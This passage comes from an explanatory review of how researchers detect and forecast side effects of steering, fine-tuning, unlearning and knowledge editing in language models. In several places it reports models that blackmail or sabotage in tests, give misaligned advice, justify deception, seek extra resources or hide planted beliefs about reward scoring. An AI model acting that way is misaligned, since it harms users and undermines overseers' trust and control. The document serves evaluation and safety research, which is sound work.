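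The more important difference appeared in a separate automated audit of a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on the dilemmas had made the test less useful, since a low score no longer meant that the model behaved well elsewhere. Anthropic had used such dilemmas in training Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training examples.

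An evaluator therefore needs at least one behavioral test that looks nothing like the training data. Small details of a scenario are also worth varying. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name.

Researchers at Anthropic consider the problem unsolved. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The successes in *Teaching Claude Why* came from trying many datasets, mostly on two older types of model, and the paper's audit covered a limited set of failures.

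Results are more encouraging for faults that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They largely preserved general capability. Each fault already had a public benchmark, which gave the agents something definite to improve, but there is no such measure for shaping a model's whole character.

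### Using capability tests to explain a safety result

Capability tests can also help explain a change in the targeted behavior. A model may give less harmful advice because it has become safer, or because it can no longer write useful advice of any kind. If its general abilities are intact, the second explanation is much less likely.

O'Brien and colleagues used eight capability benchmarks in this way. They wanted a model to learn from flawed data without becoming misaligned. Before the risky-advice training, they trained the model on 300 million tokens of invented documents about AIs that behave badly only in a special mode, marked by a new token. During the risky-advice training, the prompt put the model in that mode. When they tested it without the marker, 21% of its replies were misaligned on questions like those in the training data and 17% on the broader tests, compared with 49% and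 41% for the unprotected model.

The capability benchmarks showed no catastrophic loss. That is enough here, because a loss of two or three points in general ability could hardly explain a 24-point fall in misconduct, but it is too vague to show that nothing else had changed, which would require an equivalence margin. The model had also learned harmless features of the same training data, such as replying in German or in Shakespearean prose, so it had not simply failed to learn.

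Even if a method causes no general damage, it may not have worked for the intended reason. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues ran a further control, similar in purpose to the random vector in a steering check. They replaced the documents about bad behaviour with documents about harmless habits, such as an AI that relates every question to baking when it is in the special mode. The replacements lowered misconduct on the broader tests by 13 points on average, compared with 20 for the original documents. Much of the benefit on those tests therefore came from learning about a special mode, whatever the AI did in it.

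The strongest evidence against general damage came from changing the prompt. Telling the protected model that it was an assistant "in quarantine mode", without using the special token, raised its rates of misconduct from 21% to 51% and from 17% to 37%. The same words had no such effect before the risky-advice training. A prompt can't repair a damaged model, so the ability to give harmful advice must have been intact. The protection had partly hidden the misconduct, much as a coding model's habits can hide what it knows about history. A safety test whose score improves after fine-tuning therefore needs to be rerun with different prompts, just as MMLU does when its score falls.

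## Why side effects are hard to forecast

All the checks described so far happen after an intervention. A forecast would let a developer discard a bad steering vector or forget set without trying it, and would show which abilities to test most carefully. Forecasting is difficult because of how models store concepts, and because a change passes through many further steps of computation before it affects the output.

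### Features share dimensions

As Ronchetti noted about unlearning, models store more concepts than they have dimensions. They do this by giving features directions that partly overlap, which is called *superposition*. *Cosine similarity* measures the overlap between two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite. When two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing the activations 10 units along one also moves them 3 units along the other. According to *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), changing one feature can also alter the influence of others strongly aligned with it.

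Some of this overlap is accidental, and some reflects real relations between concepts. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of five features in three dimensions: rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. Rock, paper and scissors interfere with one another, and so do heads and tails, but the two groups don't interfere with each other. This happens if, for example, rock, paper and scissors are 120 degrees apart in a plane, and heads and tails point up and down from it. Pushing the activations one unit towards rock then moves them half a unit away from both paper and scissors, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, but doesn't change heads or tails.

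In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) tested whether overlap between the directions that represent different meanings causes side effects. They worked with word embeddings, the vectors a model starts from when it processes each token. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, they found a direction by averaging the differences between the embeddings of ten pairs of opposites. They then shifted a word's embedding along one scale, by 35% of its length, and asked the model to place the word on the other scales. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call winter kind. The side effects were proportional to the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions.

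Removing the overlap between directions can distort what the model has learned. Kozlowski and colleagues tried a transformation that other researchers had designed to reduce side effects by separating directions. The transformation lowered the correlation between the embeddings and human ratings of the same words by about 20%, probably because people also associate beauty with kindness. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that when features often occur together, a network can use their overlap to represent them more efficiently.

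The examples used to build a steering vector can also cause side effects. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a vector built from a limited set of contrasting examples may include other factors that vary with the target. For example, if the polite replies in the set are also longer, the politeness vector will probably lengthen replies, even if the model represents politeness and length separately.

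### Later layers transform the change

If overlap alone determined side effects, a developer could forecast them by comparing directions. But steering acts at a particular layer, and the later layers process the result before the model chooses a token. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, describes the effect on a later feature *j* with an approximation for small changes:

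change in feature *j* ≈ *α* ∇φⱼ(*h*) · *d*

Here *d* is the direction added to the activation *h*, and *α* is the steering strength. The gradient ∇φⱼ(*h*) is the direction in which changing *h* would raise feature *j* most. This direction can vary with *h*, so the same steering vector can raise a feature on one prompt and lower it on another.

Duan measured how consistently steering with features from *sparse autoencoders* affected a model across different texts. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, Duan compared the change in the model's output scores on each text with the average change over all texts. A consistency score of 1 means the changes always lay along the same line, and a score near 0 means they had little in common.

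On texts not used to choose the features, the groups of features tested in Pythia 70M, a very small model, had average consistency scores of 0.80 to 0.88. In Llama 3.1 8B the averages were about 0.2, so a feature's effect depended heavily on the text. The features came from different types of autoencoder in the two models, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are less consistent.

### Other components may compensate

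Several parts of a model can contribute to the same behaviour, and some may counteract changes in others. Suppose steering adds 10 units to a feature for caution, and a later component subtracts 6 in response, so only 4 reach the output. If the component can never subtract more than 6, steering by 20 units leaves 14, so doubling the steering strength more than triples the effect.

Compensation would be hard to forecast from ordinary text, because a component that responds only to unusual activations would have nothing to correct until someone steered the model. But there is little direct evidence. Neither Duan nor the larger forecasting study discussed below measured compensation separately from the other ways later layers transform a change.

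### Effects need not grow in proportion to strength

Even without compensation, benchmark scores can change abruptly. A multiple-choice answer changes only when another option overtakes the model's first choice. Suppose the correct option leads by 3 units, and each unit of steering strength reduces the lead by 1. The model answers correctly at strengths 1 and 2 but incorrectly at any strength above 3. A developer who extrapolated from the first two results would forecast no loss at higher strengths.

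Graded measures of behaviour can change more smoothly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues steered three models at five strengths each and fitted straight lines to the behaviour scores. Depending on the model, 12% to 23% of the relationships they tested departed significantly from a straight line, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The departures were small, since allowing for a curve improved the fit only slightly.

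That result applies only to moderate strengths. Ong and colleagues limited each vector to strengths that raised the perplexity of the model's replies, as measured by the unsteered model, by no more than 20%. Stronger steering can make a model's performance collapse, as happened with Claude 3 Sonnet in Anthropic's sweep.

### How steering one behaviour changes 66 others

Ong and colleagues tested how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others. The behaviours include showing empathy, admitting uncertainty, making small code changes and refusing risky requests. They built a steering vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and tested it on 96 prompts, including coding questions, complaints from angry customers and borderline harmful requests. They generated four replies to each prompt at each of five steering strengths, for a total of about 128,000 replies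 per model.

A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, graded every reply on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers calculated how much steering one across its full range of strengths changed the other's score. They counted a vector as working only if it reliably changed its target behaviour. They also corrected for the large number of pairs, so no more than about 5% of the reported side effects should be false alarms.

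| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working steering vectors, out of 67 | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Share of pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average number of side effects per vector | about 22 | about 32 | about 33 |
| Median size of a side effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The number of side effects varied widely between vectors. In Gemma 3 4B, steering the model to show more initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering it to detect harmful intent changed only 9. The largest side effect in that model came from steering it to explain policies clearly, which raised its initiative score by 1.09 points.

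Steering often made replies generally more elaborate, with more examples and suggestions, or more terse, and many of the side effects followed this pattern. It accounted for about 64% of the variation in each model's results, so a developer could catch much of the total change by checking whether replies have become longer and more detailed. But roughly half of the individual side effects were mostly due to something else. This was especially true of changes in safety behaviours in the two Gemma models.

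### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

The common shortcut of checking whether two steering vectors are similar can fail to predict whether steering with one will affect the other's behaviour. This is because the direction that produces a behaviour may differ from the direction that reveals it. When a developer adds a vector *v* to the activations, its effect on a behaviour is the dot product of *v* and that behaviour's *detector* *r*, which describes how the behaviour shows up in the activations.

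Take two behaviours, A and B, in a model with only two dimensions:

*v*_A = (1, 0), *v*_B = (0, 1)

*r*_A = (1, −0.5), *r*_B = (0.5, 1)

Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1. The vectors are at right angles, so their similarity is zero and the shortcut predicts no side effects. The actual side effects are

steering A changes B by *r*_B · *v*_A = (0.5 × 1) + (1 × 0) = +0.5

steering B changes A by *r*_A · *v*_B = (1 × 0) + (−0.5 × 1) = −0.5

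Comparing the detectors wouldn't help either, because their dot product is also zero. More generally, any similarity measure gives the same value for A and B as for B and A, so it can't predict that one side effect will be positive and the other negative.

Such mismatches are common. In 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, depending on the model, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure made it less thorough. The researchers retested these pairs, requiring strong evidence for both effects at once, and most passed, including all 39 in Gemma 3 4B.

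Plain cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variation in side effects in the three models. The best of several adjusted versions explained at most 23%. The best version differed between models, so a developer would have to measure the side effects first to know which one to use.

The shortcut is especially risky as a safety check because vectors that were more similar to the refusal direction did not increase refusal more. A vector with little similarity to that direction could therefore still make the model refuse fewer dangerous requests.

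These results seem to conflict with Kozlowski and colleagues' finding that side effects are proportional to similarity. The difference may come from their methods. Kozlowski and colleagues shifted the embedding of one word and asked the model for a single judgement about it. Ong and colleagues steered every token from a middle layer and evaluated whole replies, which gave the change many more chances to affect other behaviours.

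### A forecast from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues built a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It has three parts:

- **The steering vector**, *v*, describes the change made to the activations.
- **A propagation map**, *W*, estimates what that change will look like four or five layers later. It is a matrix fitted to the model's activations at both layers on ordinary text.
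- **A detector**, *r*, estimates how strongly the later activations express another behaviour. The researchers trained one for each behaviour, using the judging model's grades for ordinary replies.

The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is

*r*ⱼ · (*W**v*ᵢ)

In the example with A and B, suppose the later layers turn *v*_A from (1, 0) into (1, −1). The forecast effect on B becomes (0.5 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −0.5. Without the map, the forecast would be +0.5, which has the right size but the wrong sign.

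Fitting the map and the detectors took 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model, compared with the 128,000 steered replies needed to measure the side effects. The researchers then tested the forecast on behaviours whose side effects they had held back.

The table gives *rank correlations*, which compare the predicted order of the side effects, from most negative to most positive, with the measured order. A value of 1 means the orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Each range covers the three models.

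| Method | Effects of a new steering vector | Effects on a new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between vectors | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Vector and detector, without the map | 0.25–0.34 | 0.22–0.29 |
| Vector, map and detector | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Copying the results of the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47–0.52 | 0.32–0.52 |
| Highest score that measurement noise allows | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.89 |

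Adding the map improved the forecast in all six tests, which supports the view that later layers matter. Copying earlier results worked even better, so a developer who has already measured many vectors on a model can improve on the forecast by using the result for the closest one.

Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast was right 68% to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

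### What "predictable" means here

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, that side effects are "largely predictable". The forecast's rank correlations were 0.27 to 0.39. Squaring them shows that the forecast accounts for about 7% to 15% of the variation in the order of the side effects. These correlations cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the researchers' detectors recognised well. When the researchers included all 67, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.30.

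Cosine similarity was also right about direction in 66% to 75% of its own top-ranked cases. The forecast did slightly better on each model, but the differences could be due to chance. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it covers behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector.

The forecast also misses most of the largest side effects. Suppose a developer checks the 100 side effects that the forecast ranks highest out of 1,000 possible ones. At the rates Ong and colleagues found, those would include only about 20 of the 100 largest effects. The forecast would get the direction right for at least 18 of those 20, but the developer would have no warning of the other 80.

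Most of the error comes from the detectors. When the researchers steered the model and applied the detectors to the real change in its activations, the forecasts were hardly better on average than those made with the map. When they instead refitted the detectors to measured side effects, the rank correlation for new vectors rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. Better detectors could improve the forecast considerably, but fitting them this way requires many of the measurements that the forecast is meant to replace.

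The forecast estimates how a judging model would grade behaviours such as empathy or initiative, not how accurately the steered model would answer MMLU or RACE questions. A forecast of longer, more cautious replies is not evidence that the model will still understand a reading passage, or that it won't. The grades are also uncertain. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judging model's grades, and only four behaviours met the researchers' preset standard for agreement between the two.

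### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

For fine-tuning, a simpler measure may indicate how much a model has forgotten. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers written in advance, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU. For similar gains on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting.

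The best predictor they found was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task. It can be measured without running any of the old benchmarks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a large model knows.

Researchers studied the relationship between how much a network changes and how much it forgets most closely in a toy setting. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothes and to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct, so two networks could both be perfect on the digits even if one had changed much more than the other from the original network.

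In this setting, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (*R*² = 0.96). The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used. A small change to the weights therefore doesn't reliably indicate, on its own, that the model has kept its other abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea by controlling the KL divergence directly. They calculated which correct digit labels would keep the network closest to the original, then trained it on those labels. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence on the new task should damage old abilities.

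The relationship was weaker in language models, where *R*² was 0.71 (a correlation of about 0.84). *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports a still weaker correlation of 0.52 (an *R*² of 0.27) over 18 training runs on two small models.

Part of the gap comes from combining results from different tasks. The runs covered instruction following, MMLU and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. KL divergence was far larger on Countdown than on the other two. For example, reinforcement learning on Countdown gave a Llama model a KL divergence of 70.6 with no measurable forgetting. Supervised training on instruction following gave the same model a smaller divergence of 61.1 but lowered its average score on other tasks by 26 points.

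The correlations, calculated separately for each task from the published results, are 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each is imprecise because it comes from only six runs.

Those higher correlations mostly reflect the difference between the two kinds of training, since reinforcement learning produced both low KL divergence and little forgetting. KL divergence poorly predicted which of two supervised methods would cause less forgetting. One method trained the model on its own correct answers, and the other on answers from a larger model. In four of the six comparisons, the method with the larger KL divergence caused less forgetting. For example, when the Llama model was trained on MMLU, its own answers gave a KL divergence of 39.3 and a 34.6-point loss on other tasks, while the larger model's answers gave a KL divergence of 48.4 and a 28.9-point loss.

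KL divergence is also limited as a forecast, because developers can't measure it until they have started training the model. It is mainly useful as a warning during training. A developer can measure it at regular intervals and run the full set of benchmarks when it rises sharply. The threshold for running them has to be set for each task, since a KL divergence of 70 came with almost no damage in one case and a divergence of 3 came with a 14-point loss in another.

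### Forecasting damage from the forget set

The unlearning study by Su and colleagues does make its forecasts before the intervention. For each pair of forget set and test texts, it predicts a damage ratio:

ρ = log(perplexity of test texts after ÷ before) / log(perplexity of forget set after ÷ before)

A ratio of 0 means that unlearning didn't reduce the model's performance on the test texts, and a ratio of 1 means that performance fell as much on them as on the forget set. The forecasting program has no access to the unlearned model and uses 80 measurements of the texts, such as their length, the variety of their vocabulary and the distance in average meaning between the test texts and the forget set. That distance was the strongest single predictor, and performance fell more on test texts that were closer to the forget set.

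Su and colleagues trained three types of prediction model on forget sets from nine topics, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. They then tested the models on a tenth topic, kept aside throughout. The table gives *R*² for each unlearning algorithm. The middle column shows the result for the type that did best on the first nine topics, which is how a developer would have to choose. The last column shows the best result that any of the three types achieved on the tenth topic, which nobody could have selected in advance.

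| Algorithm and language model | Left-out topics among the first nine | Tenth topic, type chosen beforehand | Tenth topic, best type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| NPO, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| NPO, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| UNDIAL, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| UNDIAL, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

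The forecasts for UNDIAL were accurate on both language models. For gradient ascent and NPO, they accounted for only about half of the variation on the tenth topic when the type of prediction model was fixed beforehand. These figures come from a single extra topic and could change considerably with another. The paper's rank correlations for UNDIAL on the left-out topics are harder to interpret, because the text gives 0.86 to 0.90 across both language models but a separate table gives 0.59 for Llama under the same procedure.

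The ratio measures damage relative to the amount of forgetting, so the developer also has to know how strong the unlearning will be to predict the total damage. Suppose the ratio for some history texts is 0.5. If unlearning multiplies the forget set's perplexity by 5.2, the history texts' perplexity rises by a factor of 2.3 (the square root of 5.2). If it multiplies the forget set's perplexity by only 1.2, the history texts' perplexity rises by about 10%.

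Preparing the forecast also takes work. Su and colleagues trained their predictor on the results of 90 unlearning runs for each combination of algorithm and language model. That work could be worthwhile for a company that often receives requests to remove data, but not for a developer who plans to unlearn only one forget set.

### Size, location and direction

A developer may want to know how much total damage an intervention will do, which abilities it will affect, or whether a particular behaviour will increase or decrease. A method that predicts one of these may be of little use for predicting the others.

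Total side effects are somewhat easier to forecast than individual ones. Ong and colleagues applied the propagation map to each steering vector and measured the length of the result. This length had rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 with the vector's total side effects, partly because the researchers had steered less strongly with more disruptive vectors. After they adjusted for this, the correlations were 0.27 to 0.60, and the lowest, for Gemma 3 4B, was no longer statistically significant.

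Duan used properties measured before steering to forecast how many later features a steering feature would disturb. The rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 across four models. The best single predictor in GPT-2 small was how closely other features crowded around the steering feature's direction, while in Llama 3.1 8B it was the size of the feature's direct effect on the output scores. A developer therefore has to fit the forecast again for each model.

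When Duan used the forecast to choose features in Llama, the features expected to be clean disturbed 26% fewer later features per unit of effect than those expected to be messy. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference was only 4%.

| Forecast | When it is available | Total damage | Location | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues' map and detectors | Before steering | Moderate | Weak | Often right for the cases ranked highest |
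| Duan's feature measurements | Before steering, after test runs on other features | Moderate | No | No |
| KL divergence on the new task | During or after fine-tuning | Moderate to strong within one task | No | No |
| Su and colleagues' text measurements | Before unlearning, after many practice runs | Only relative to the amount of forgetting | Moderate to strong | No |

None of these forecasts is accurate enough to replace a test, but they can help a developer decide what to test first. Past results are often a better guide. When Ong and colleagues used their forecast to pick five behaviours to check for each new vector, an average of 1.3 to 1.7 of the five were among the largest side effects. Picking the five behaviours that other vectors had changed most raised the average to 2.1 to 2.7. Some behaviours are easier to disturb than others, so a developer who steers the same model repeatedly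 should keep a list of the most easily disturbed ones.

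## Finding changes that no chosen benchmark covers

Every check described so far starts with a list of things to test, and the forecasts only rank the items on such a list, so these methods miss changes in behaviours that nobody listed. An evaluator can instead give the original and changed models the same prompts, ask a third model how their replies differ, and keep only the differences that also appear in new replies. Pope and colleagues built a complete procedure of this kind and applied it to three real interventions.

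### From paired replies to tested hypotheses

They drew prompts from three collections. Persona has 135 categories of statements, such as ones a narcissistic or an agreeable person might make, and each prompt asks whether the model would say the statement. BOLD supplies the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions, religions and politics, which the model has to finish. The third is TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The procedure has five steps:

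1. **Group the prompts.** Persona already has categories. For the other two, software puts prompts with similar meanings together, making 50 groups from BOLD and 15 from TruthfulQA.
2. **Collect replies.** Both models answer the same prompts in free text, with the same sampling settings.
3. **Propose a difference.** For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 replies from each model and describes how they differ in at most 100 words. This description is the hypothesis.
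4. **Test it blind.** A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next 80B, reads the hypothesis and one reply to a prompt that GPT-5 has not seen. Without knowing which model wrote the reply, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of the original model. It does this for 120 to 400 replies per hypothesis in the three real cases, half from each model.
5. **Summarise.** GPT-5 sorts the surviving hypotheses into themes.

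The blind test produces an *AUC*, the chance that a random reply from the original model gets a higher rating than a random reply from the changed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the ratings perfectly separate the two models' replies. A hypothesis that fits only the 20 pairs given to GPT-5 will score about 0.5 on new replies.

Without a correction, 135 tests at the 5% level would produce about seven false alarms between identical models. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than the Bonferroni and Holm corrections. It limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, here to 5%. It sorts the *M* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *i* for which

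*p*₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (*i*/*M*) × 0.05

It then accepts every hypothesis up to that rank. If 41 of 135 pass, the 41st-smallest *p*-value was at most 0.015, and on average about two of the 41 would be false. A Bonferroni correction would have required a *p*-value of at most 0.00037 for each accepted hypothesis.

Without such a correction, these searches are unreliable. Madras, Wang and colleagues (*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, 2026) tested several methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour, and between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Setting aside half the queries for a corrected test lowered that share to about their 10% target, but the number of true findings fell by 36% on average. They used a variant of the correction that remains valid however the hypotheses depend on one another. Pope and colleagues used the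 ordinary version, which lacks that guarantee, and many of their hypotheses overlap, so the 5% in their study is approximate.

### Recovering planted personas

To test whether the procedure can find a known change, Pope and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power, and compared its replies with those it gave without the instruction. They ran this test four times for each of 36 personas and looked only at hypotheses from the 35 prompt categories unrelated to the persona. In every run, at least one of these hypotheses described the persona correctly, and on average 65% of the categories produced a correct hypothesis. That figure was 88% for the persona that wanted to influence the world but only 10% for the one that opposed LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was less likely to adopt that persona.

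This was an easy test because the instruction affected nearly every reply. The average AUC was 0.94, far above the values for the real interventions. The result shows that the procedure can identify a strong change but gives little evidence about weak ones.

### Three real interventions

The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets.

| Intervention | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
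|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation, Llama 3.1 8B | 108 (0.74) | 25 (0.70) | 13 (0.71) |
| Ten ROME edits, Llama 3 8B | 41 (0.63) | 37 (0.71) | 13 (0.71) |
| Unlearning Harry Potter, Llama 2 7B | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The tests differed in sensitivity because Qwen rated 120 replies per hypothesis for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning. The unlearned model had the most sensitive test but still showed the fewest differences. The extra ratings for editing may partly explain why it produced more findings than distillation on BOLD.

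**Knowledge editing.** The ten edits raised accuracy on the edited facts from 36% to 98%. Persona scores, calculated the usual way by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", changed by only about 0.015 on average. Broad benchmarks might not have revealed a problem either, since 20 ROME edits barely lowered Llama 2's MMLU score in Li and colleagues' tests.

The written replies had changed much more. When asked to finish sentences about American film and television actors, the edited model often described the actors as political prisoners, exiles or human-rights campaigners from Albania or the Soviet Union. One edit had placed a man's death in Tirana, Albania's capital, and another had placed a man's death in Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. The match suggests that the edited facts leaked into unrelated text, as the overlap between keys would allow. It does not prove this, because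 the replies also mentioned Belarus, which was in none of the edits, and nobody repeated the experiment with ten different facts.

The edited model also tended to answer personal statements with rating scales and diagnostic labels, as if writing a psychological questionnaire. Pope and colleagues suspect that it learned this from the rigid question format of the edits. They also report an ethical drift, including that the model became more likely to justify deception and to describe a sandbox as a prison. The evidence for this drift is weaker, because the hypotheses about deception and the sandbox had AUCs of about 0.58, compared with 0.88 for the one about actors.

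The count of 41 had a standard deviation of 12 between runs. It also depends on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did the blind rating, 9 to 29 of the 135 hypotheses passed, depending on the settings.

On Persona prompts, GPT-5 proposed 135 differences between the original model and the one that had unlearned Harry Potter, but the blind test rejected them all. This is reassuring about both the model and the procedure. On BOLD prompts, about ten proposed differences passed the test. The unlearned model more often left blanks, asked the user to supply the missing word, or gave people the wrong profession or office. None of these differences mentioned Harry Potter, so the damage had reached facts about other people and subjects.

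That finding is fragile. The highest AUC was 0.64. When Pope and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other judges, only one hypothesis passed with the first and two with the second, across all three collections. Qwen was generally the better judge, so it may have detected something real that the others missed, but a developer should confirm such a weak signal before acting on it.

The reasoning distillation comparison used a base Llama model and a version of it trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model analysed the prompt step by step, described itself as an AI without feelings or goals of its own, and rejected harmful or deceptive suggestions more consistently. The base model told personal anecdotes and went off topic.

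Pope and colleagues suggest that the distilled model's greater caution, which looks like a helpful side effect of training on reasoning, came from DeepSeek's own training with human feedback. Training on almost any assistant's replies might have had a similar effect, because a base model has never learned to act as an assistant. Comparing the distilled model with Llama's chat version would help to separate these two explanations.

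This case also shows that a written description can reveal a change that barely affects a score. On Persona's narcissism statements, the yes-or-no score rose by only 0.04, yet the hypothesis had an AUC of 0.90. The distilled model agreed with the statements about as often as before, but it now discussed what they meant instead of simply endorsing or rejecting them.

### Cost and blind spots

The procedure costs about $0.09 per hypothesis in GPT-5 and Qwen fees, or around $18 for all 200 hypotheses about one intervention. Generating the replies costs extra, and Pope and colleagues generated at least 16,000 replies for each combination of intervention and prompt collection.

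The results depend on the prompts. Without the BOLD prompts, the unlearned model would have looked almost unchanged. So a developer should include prompts from the model's actual use and prompts close to the target of the change.

The method also misses rare failures. Suppose an intervention makes a model give dangerous advice in 3.4% of its replies, the original never does, and nothing else in the replies helps the judge. The AUC is then at most

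0.034 × 1 + 0.966 × 0.5 = 0.517

which is well below the lowest AUC of any hypothesis that passed in the three cases, about 0.57.

A difference can pass the blind test even if it is harmless or part of its description is false. For example, a hypothesis might be that the changed model is more formal, less accurate and more likely to use lists. If the lists alone are enough to identify the model, the whole hypothesis passes. The themes call for the same caution, because no statistical test is run after the final summary.

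### Other ways to compare two versions

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, also compare replies, but they report two numbers for each hypothesis about how the models differ. *Frequency* is the share of new prompts on which one model shows the behaviour more than the other. *Accuracy* is the share of those prompts on which the model named in the hypothesis is the one that shows it more. They used prompts from real chatbot conversations to test a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. A single combined score would have made this rare but very reliable difference look like a weak finding.

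Their method failed on a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was female. It found two real side effects, that the model's replies had become shorter and less factual, but missed the assumption because the model never stated it in reply to those prompts.

Comparing two models' next-token scores can sometimes reveal changes that their replies don't show. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary web text and compares the scores they give to every possible next token. At each position, the program records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts which tokens appear most often. Kocher, West and colleagues tested this on a Llama model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about how AI training rewards answers, and had then trained to hide them. The list of most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. For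 example, "chocolate" matched a belief that recipes score higher if they contain it.

Kocher and colleagues knew the 52 beliefs when they matched the words to them. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would have a lead but wouldn't yet know what the model does differently. The two versions must also use the same tokens, and the evaluator needs access to the scores.

Comparing activations gives similar leads. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged the differences between two models' activations on the first five tokens of random texts. An AI agent with this information identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with them. The traces of fine-tuning were weaker when the training data included ordinary text, though Kocher and colleagues'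 method still worked fairly well on such models. A developer checking for side effects already knows the aim, so the useful leads are those unrelated to it.

### Turning a discovery into a fixed test

A difference found by searching is unconfirmed until the developer tests it on new questions, and the largest differences should be expected to shrink because they are partly due to luck. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested seven kinds of conduct in a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. One of the clearest changes in the first test was in self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs. The share of acceptable answers dropped by about 18 points in that test and by 12 points with newly written questions.

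Kaplan's other precautions suit any discovered difference:

- **Define the answers in advance.** On self-interest, a reply seeks the extra resource, declines it or hedges, and only declining counts as acceptable.
- **Treat rewordings as one question.** Kaplan wrote 30 questions with six wordings each. The margin of error has to reflect 30 independent questions, because answers to rewordings tend to agree.
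- **Test each model against itself.** Two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by about 3 points.
- **Check the scorer.** Reviewers labelled a sample of replies without seeing the scoring model's labels, and agreed with it on 96% of the replies that took a clear position.
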